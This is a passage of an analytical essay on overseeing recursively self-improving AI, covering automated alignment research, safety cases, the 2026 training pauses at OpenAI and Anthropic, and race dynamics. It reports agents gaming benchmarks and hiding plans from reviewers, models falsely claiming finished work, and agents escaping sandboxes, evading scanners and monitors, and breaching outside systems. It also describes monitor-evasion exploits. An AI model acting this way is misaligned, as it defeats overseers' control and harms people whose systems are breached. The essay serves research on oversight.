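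Developers also have to decide what to compare each generation with. If each is allowed to score 1% worse than its predecessor, twenty generations could pass every test and still lose 18% in total. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring any loss of ability against the original model. The system attacks a model, trains it on the attacks that worked, and accepts an update only if it makes the model safer without reducing its usefulness too much. If no update passes, the process ends. Across four models, the average success rate of one kind of attack excluded from training fell from 86% to 31%.

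This is good evidence that correction between rounds can work when the test stays fixed and the model can't change it. However, Zheng and colleagues were dealing with users who trick a model into harmful answers, which are much easier to recognise than a change in a model's goals.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is the strongest evidence that AI systems can do some of the repair work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten failures in small models that anyone can download. The failures were sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy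 violations, reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

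$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

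The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods helped in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, used to provoke bad behaviour. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which suggests that the variety of tests was much of the reason the other improvements did.

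For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

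The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The team doesn't treat this as a direct contest and proposes a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

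One smaller experiment came closer to recursion. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model had done a good deal to align a stronger one. But the gap in ability was only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the team used the same kind of audit both to guide the work and to judge it.

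The agents also cheated sometimes. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which were among the methods it reported. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The agents, the reviewer and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if they shared blind spots. The team says its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

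Nobody has tested whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model could easily undergo before it helps build the next one. The method also can't target a failure that has no benchmark. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that slow feedback on these faults would let capabilities improve faster than alignment. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's alignment blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

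### Safety assessments that look right and aren't

The team chose problems with clear scores partly because of a warning from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. New agents that pass then help assess their own successors. The researchers argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent is secretly working against its developers, because the assessment could be convincing but wrong.

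They think two judgments are especially hard to check. The first is what safer tests reveal about a dangerous system's behaviour, since researchers can't put it in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does. The second is how to combine many results that may depend on the same assumption. Suppose the odds that a new system is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it is still 33%, so treating them as independent would make the assessment far too confident even if each paper's own result were correct.

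Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse. Training a model on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as storing a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures from the companies' own documents. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

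People can catch many such errors today, and human research has undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues explain how a false assessment could arise, but they don't estimate how often one would. Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, arguing that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on the evaluation methods themselves, including ways to detect and prevent scheming. Whether that helps depends on testing the checkers with known faults. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment of this kind, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. The results would give developers an estimate of $c$, at least for the kinds of error the first team thought to plant.

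Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI's own tests showed "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's written reasoning compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety rules.

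A model can therefore behave better while its developers become less able to tell why. Competition may make this harder to reverse. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

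### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer states its claims, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claims, so that a reviewer can challenge a particular step rather than argue over a general impression.

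OpenAI's proposal is useful mainly for its timing, since a check before public release may come too late if the company already uses the model in its own research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A safety case before training would come earlier than either of these checks.

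A safety case for a training run would also be harder to write, because there is no successor to test before the run begins. The developer has to base its argument on earlier models, the strength of the computer systems that will contain the new one, and its plans to monitor and interrupt the run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run in August after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing. Requiring a safety case would oblige a company to make its argument before every run, rather than after something goes wrong.

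Nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for a powerful model that may be misaligned. Researchers have outlined one based on containing and monitoring the model, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated it.

### Testing what the staff understand

The value of a safety case also depends on the people who sign it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent auditors without AI help. These would test whether the signatories understand what they are signing. Bodkin and colleagues want the audits because they think the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers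 who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, saved no significant time.

The audit works like the oral examination for a doctorate. It covers the design, the code, how the team did the work, and what the team found. No single person can answer for a large project, so each key aspect needs only one member of the responsible team who understands it. Auditors examine only a sample to limit the cost, and a team that fails can appeal.

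These requirements are demanding enough to expose a team that merely approved its agents' output. But the audits don't examine why a model behaves as it does, which is what a company most needs to know before it lets the model work on its successor. A team could meet every requirement and still have built a system with the wrong aims.

Comprehension audits therefore work best when the company also tests its oversight. Bodkin and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal to have an AI system sabotage experiments and see whether the company's usual monitoring catches the sabotage. A company that did both would know whether its staff understood the work and how often its monitors missed a fault.

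### Why the safeguard has to be outside

All these checks assume that the system can't change them. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) construct programs that can, because they are capable of complete self-modification. They base the construction on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. They find no evidence that current language models have such full access to themselves.

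An argument for outside safeguards follows in four steps:

1. The program can replace any part of its own description.
2. The safeguard is part of that description.
3. The program can therefore produce a version of itself without the safeguard, and whether it does so depends on its aims.
4. If people want a safeguard that works even when the aims are wrong, they have to keep it where the program can't rewrite it.

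An internal safeguard can still survive when a system rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any of its code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial by its own standard. If that standard gives enough weight to a safeguard, the machine will keep the safeguard. But the safeguard then protects people only as long as the standard is right, so it can't serve as an independent check on the standard.

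Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible modification. A checker can avoid this problem by approving only changes that it can show to be acceptable. It will reject some good changes, a loss developers may be willing to accept. The result is not a reason to prefer a human committee to an automated checker, because people have no known procedure that avoids the limit either.

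The argument therefore doesn't show that the outside safeguard must be a human institution. The safeguard could be a read-only chip, a separate computer holding the keys needed to start a training run, or a fixed test like the one in ReSI. It could also be a different AI system, provided the first one couldn't influence it.

The case for a human institution is that fixed tests go out of date and somebody has to replace them. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need revision for more capable models. If the AI system writes the replacement, the safeguard is again part of the self-improvement loop it is meant to check. If a second AI system writes it, somebody has to vouch for that system and decide when to update it. People can end this regress by keeping the final say, or they can accept a safeguard that never changes and becomes less useful with each generation of AI.

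Human institutions can also become part of the self-improvement loop they oversee. Pu and colleagues warn that oversight weakens if a system can modify the procedures for auditing it or for restoring an earlier version. A review board that sees only summaries written by the system has a similar problem, even if the system can't change the board's rules. A locked chip may be more independent than such a board, but unlike the chip, the board has the authority to change the rules.

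### Would an AI system hold back by itself?

Some scholars have argued that an AI system would have the same reason as its makers to avoid creating something it can't control, which would give people a safeguard without having to build it. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, makes this case with an economic model. In the model, an AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and whoever has more power can take everything from anyone with less. More power would let the AI seize more metal, but Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on specialist AI systems, and that gaining power takes a specialist in power.

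That specialist would want power for its own purposes and would soon be stronger than its creator. It would take the creator's resources, leaving no paperclips at all. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still switch on a research specialist, because in the model research alone doesn't give a system the means to take anything. Gans's result therefore rules out one kind of successor but allows much of what people now call recursive self-improvement.

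The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that improvement needs a separate agent. Gans admits that the danger would return if a single system could improve itself and remain committed to its original goal. He says his conditions may provide some assurance, but that he isn't calling for complacency.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, criticises Gans's assumptions and tries to do without them. He argues that AI systems would find it about as hard to align their successors as people do. Even if a system gave its successor the same training goal, the successor might learn a different goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them after it had enough for every chest.

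Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, AI systems would see the danger before they could improve themselves safely, and would wait. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

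At present, companies decide to train new models, and AI systems do the work they are given. Sonnet 5 helped to align a more capable model because researchers asked it to. This doesn't refute Salib, since Sonnet 5 may have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten, but it shows that his argument offers little protection while people are the ones choosing to build more capable models. An AI system that did want to prevent its own replacement might also do so by secretly sabotaging the research, which developers wouldn't want as a safeguard.

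Such a system would hold back to avoid building successors that threatened its own aims, not to protect people. Once it could align successors with those aims, it would have no reason to wait. Salib therefore rates the cases in which alignment comes early as highly dangerous. Methods like those in Anthropic's August study could make the process safer if the AI system doing the aligning shares people's aims, but they could remove its only reason for restraint if it doesn't.

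### Who accepts the evidence, and how much risk

Someone has to review the tests, the safety case and the audit results and decide whether the new system may start work. The risk of failure in one generation isn't enough to base that decision on, because the risk accumulates. A company that accepts a 1% risk in each generation accepts about 18% over twenty generations. To keep the total at 1%, it could accept only about 0.05% per generation. Nobody who approves one model at a time will notice the accumulated risk unless someone sets a limit for the whole series.

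A good track record won't establish that the failure rate is very low. After twenty generations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be almost 14% per generation. Developers can run thousands of tests on each model, but those tests may all miss the same problem, so the final estimate will depend on judgment about how the evidence fits together. Reasonable experts will disagree about that estimate, perhaps by a factor of a hundred.

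Engineers can narrow that disagreement, but someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the company's leaders now make that decision. Outside auditors could make it instead, or at least have the power to veto it, depending on what the law allows.

Whoever decides also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence, which may be the usual result as models get harder to interpret. OpenAI released Astra after outside testers couldn't determine whether it was safe. A rule requiring the developer to prove the model safe first would have prevented the release.

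## Slowing or stopping the work inside a company

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some frontier training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI halted more in September. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's slowdown over Astra may have been the first time a leading developer publicly held a model back because of its hacking ability. Before that, a company's written policy was almost the only evidence of how it would treat a model it didn't trust.

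### The pauses of 2026

Four pauses are public, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | A long-running model kept getting around its restrictions | Internal use of that model | Work on other models | OpenAI hasn't said | New monitoring caught far more misbehaviour and missed only minor cases |
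| OpenAI, July to August | The attack on Hugging Face, then signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models' unauthorised actions during security tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Apparently, lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some training environments | Manual review or better monitoring |
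| OpenAI, September | An agent reached an outside chatbot from a closed environment | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Up to 11 days | AI agents searched for escape routes and OpenAI closed those they found |

OpenAI writes "we" throughout its posts on these pauses and doesn't name the person or committee that ordered them. Press reports likewise attribute Anthropic's pause only to the company.

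The earliest pause was the closest to how developers would like the process to work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions asked for a GitHub submission, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in) and submitted the results to GitHub. On another task, it split a password-like token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The company then replayed some of the old situations before restoring limited access.

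OpenAI published this account on 20 July. On the same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI models to the attack on Hugging Face.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared each kind of work separately. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold (Fortune, 2026).

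Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's written safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI announced this on 7 August. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

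OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and gave models a chance to break into the surrounding systems. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it is less convincing because Astra can recognise many tests. The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, so a company under pressure from a rival could free up a good deal of computing power by monitoring less.

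Anthropic's pause followed two sets of incidents. In one, Claude models broke into real computer systems because a contractor's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet, as Anthropic recalls in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the other, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause at the end of August, though OODA Loop adds that some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools.

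Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This matters for the engineering view because Leike's optimism about alignment rests largely on Anthropic's automated audits.

### Two and a half hours in September

OpenAI paused training in September after an agent reached the internet during a search task. On 20 September, the agent was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web during a training run. But the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and the agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until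 somebody stopped it by hand.

The failed shutdown led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped the run, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August, OpenAI had told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. Either a working switch or a rule that everyone understood would probably have ended the run much sooner.

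OpenAI abandoned that model and extended the pause to all its most capable ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. OpenAI seems to have counted its figure of 11 days from 20 September. It decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so that pause may have lasted only about six days.

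Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may remain. METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

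The pause stopped OpenAI from releasing new models only briefly. Zvi Mowshowitz listed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the releases in the week in November when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

### The outside company that noticed first

A company can stop a dangerous run only if somebody realises it is dangerous. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that AI agents had carried out the attack and that the company didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI's security alert came three days later.

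OpenAI had earlier warnings. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, about eight weeks before the company made the connection. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the message board was, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The agents soon set up another message board.

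OpenAI might also have prevented the attack with a technique it already used. It was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a clearer case of a developer leaving a safety method unused than the release of Astra was. But OpenAI doesn't attribute the gap to competition. It says it had concentrated monitoring on the work it thought riskiest.

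Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the tests with reduced safeguards, but its staff had to clean up after the attack. When they asked commercial AI models to help analyse it, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so they had to use an open model on their own machines.

Other outsiders took longer to learn of incidents. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and TechSpot reports that the authorities learned of it only in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a similar delay after agents turned a wiki page into a message board. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a company failed to pause when it should have.

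### Restraint or damage control

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that companies can restrain themselves. The company called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it stopped more kinds of work than it had in August and discarded a model it had been training. It did so because its safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and the model could reach it. A company that acted only after serious harm would have patched the gap and continued. OpenAI said in a statement that it expects to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

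Before its incidents became public, Anthropic had also put safety work ahead of research where necessary. Gizmodo reports that, as part of this effort, it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from early April.

The summer pauses look worse. Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped training after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each company wrote its own conditions for resuming, decided that it had met them, and told the public afterwards. Nolan (2026) calls Anthropic the second leading company to reveal such a pause, and OpenAI had disclosed its own about two weeks earlier. So for much of the summer, both rivals were holding back some of their work, and neither had to pause while the other pulled ahead.

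These cases are evidence that companies can restrain themselves under fairly easy conditions. Each pause lasted days or weeks and ended when engineers had repaired or replaced something specific, such as a sandbox or a monitor. None tested what a company would do if it suspected a model of hiding its aims and had nothing specific to repair. A responsible company might then have to stay paused for months without knowing when it could resume, while customers and investors asked why. The closest case is Astra, which OpenAI released after outside testers couldn't establish whether it was safe.

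### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with one that depends on its lead over competitors.

Anthropic had hoped that others would follow its example. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical blog summary, OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks, but no other company promised to stop training, and the US government didn't pass a law. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace. It has replaced the hard stop with published safety goals, which it says are not commitments.

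Critics of Anthropic's new policy object that a promise to pause only while ahead is weakest when a pause is most needed. Suppose three companies are within weeks of each other and none can show that its next model is safe. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop. Under the new policy, it can continue because it has no significant lead, and if its rivals adopted the same rule, all three could continue even though the danger would be no smaller. Another objection is that the old pledge was valuable because keeping it could require a sacrifice. Employees, customers and lawmakers could hold Anthropic to a plain promise far more easily than to a judgment about how far ahead it is.

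Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a pause by one company would leave everyone else's pace unchanged. There is some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down over the summer without any agreement. But they slowed down only for weeks, and each had its own incidents to deal with, so this is weak evidence of how others would respond to a long pause by one company. Anthropic's summer pause also shows that a company can stop some work without a pledge, though the pledge was meant for a time when stopping would mean giving up much more.

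### Who can order a stop

At OpenAI, the staff who receive the most serious alerts are supposed to pause an individual run themselves. Senior management decides on larger pauses, and the Safety and Security Committee sits above senior management. When OpenAI announced the committee in 2024, four directors, including Altman, led it, and it could only make recommendations to the board, as ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"* reported. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

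The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a company controlled by a non-profit foundation. The committee belongs to the foundation and, under terms that Delaware's attorney general published, can demand safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The terms specifically mention releases, so this power may not cover a model that OpenAI uses only in its own research. OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in its August and September posts about pausing, so outsiders can't tell whether it took part.

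The foundation can also replace the company's directors. OpenAI's board tried something comparable in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal authority because the non-profit controlled the company. But within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees were threatening to follow him there. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

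An outside law firm later concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't caused the dismissal, so the crisis didn't directly test a safety stop. But it showed that a board with clear authority over a company can still be unable to use it when employees and investors can take the company's value elsewhere. A power to block one release may be easier to use, because the chief executive and staff can keep their jobs.

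Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, but the trustees can't tell engineers to end a training run. To stop one, they would have to appoint directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, which is close to what OpenAI's board attempted. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the employees might win a dispute like the one at OpenAI by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

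Anthropic's share offering in November seems to leave the founders in control, but the share price would now show the cost of a long pause every day, and many employees own shares. The offering also requires the company to tell investors about serious risks, which is how the public learned that Anthropic had met its own threshold for automated research.

The offering also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose. While such a company is private, shareholders generally need to own a combined 2% of it to sue over that balance. For a company worth $500 billion, that would be $10 billion in shares. Once its shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Shareholders could use this right if they thought the directors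 were neglecting safety, or if they thought a pause had gone on too long.

### Pressure from staff

In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back their chief executive. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants employees to use that power to make AI companies more careful. He argues that these companies fear losing talented people who decide they are working for "the bad guys", and that staff can object faster than governments can legislate.

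Such pressure has worked before. In May 2024, former employees and journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the shares of departing staff who wouldn't promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the practice within days. Anthropic also promised to rewrite part of a draft federal bill after critics said the bill would make it too hard for governments to halt dangerous training. Wiblin thinks the changes Anthropic has offered so far don't fix the main problem, and he urges its employees to keep objecting.

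Companies can push back too. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin reports that OpenAI gave them different reasons, all of which he considers weak, and later cited a larger breach of trust without explaining it. Reporting by The Wall Street Journal suggests that the dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. If the researchers did leak confidential material, OpenAI could have had an ordinary reason to dismiss them. Even so, colleagues who see a safety problem may now be more hesitant to talk to anyone outside the company.

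Staff who want to protest also have money at stake. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has since pledged to donate his equity. Few employees are likely to go that far. Anthropic's listing should eventually let more of them sell their shares. That would make it easier to resign on principle, but it would also give those who stay a reason to avoid anything that lowers the share price. When worried researchers resign, the company loses some of the people most likely to ask for a pause, and a competitor may hire them.

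## Holding competitors and other countries to the same limit

A company that pauses its own training runs can't make others do the same. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called on all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

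### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The table gives the value of each outcome to them, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 (rival gets 8) | 2 (rival gets 10) |
| Company rushes | 10 (rival gets 2) | 4 (rival gets 4) |

A company that rushes gets 10 instead of 8 if its rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival also rushes. Rushing is better either way, so both companies rush and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies after the attack on Hugging Face.

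An agreement to be careful changes this only if breaking it costs something. Suppose inspectors catch a company that rushes with probability $q$, and the company then pays a penalty $F$. Against a careful rival, rushing is now worth $10 - qF$ on average, so being careful is better when

$$10 - qF < 8, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad qF > 2$$

With a penalty of 5, inspectors have to catch more than 40% of violations to make care the better choice. A company gains 2 by rushing whether its rival rushes or takes care, so the same threshold applies in both cases, provided that both companies face the penalty.

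Engineers and institutions each supply one factor in that product. Detection is largely technical work, such as tracking chips and checking logs. A penalty needs someone with the authority to impose it, such as a court that can fine a company or a government that can cut off its chips. If detection is impossible, no penalty will deter anyone. If the penalty is 2 or less, companies gain nothing by being careful, even if inspectors catch every violation. Strength in one factor can partly make up for weakness in the other. For example, a penalty of 20 would work with a detection rate just above 10%.

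False alarms raise the detection rate needed for deterrence. If inspectors wrongly accuse a careful company with probability $f$, the condition becomes $(q-f)F > 2$. With a penalty of 5 and false accusations 10% of the time, inspectors have to catch more than 50% of violations. Higher stakes raise the required rate much further. If a lone rusher expected to gain 50 instead of 10, because winning would bring lasting dominance, a penalty of 5 wouldn't deter it even if it was certain to get caught.

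Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the more safety it gave up, the likelier a disaster for everyone. More teams and more hostility between them can make disaster likelier, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a few more corners might put it ahead.

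The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have no agreement to enforce, so all they learn from transparency is how close the race is. Companies with an agreement need to know whether their rivals are complying. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the work from MIT and Columbia, in which transparency helped rival companies slow down together. An inspector could report whether a company had stayed within the limit without telling its rivals how advanced its models were. Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds.

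Not every race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company thinks rushing is so dangerous that being the only one to rush is worth 7 to it instead of 10. Then it prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, even without a penalty, though it would still rush if it expected its rival to. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute call this situation "Trust", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains. Both sides want to pause, but each fears that the other won't. Good evidence of danger can therefore partly replace a penalty, if both sides believe it.

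### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the game, this is an offer to be careful as long as the rival is, which is worth little until someone can check. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Detecting a secret run would be harder than detecting other weapons, and verifying that nobody has one would be harder still. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but said that such arrangements took decades to build.

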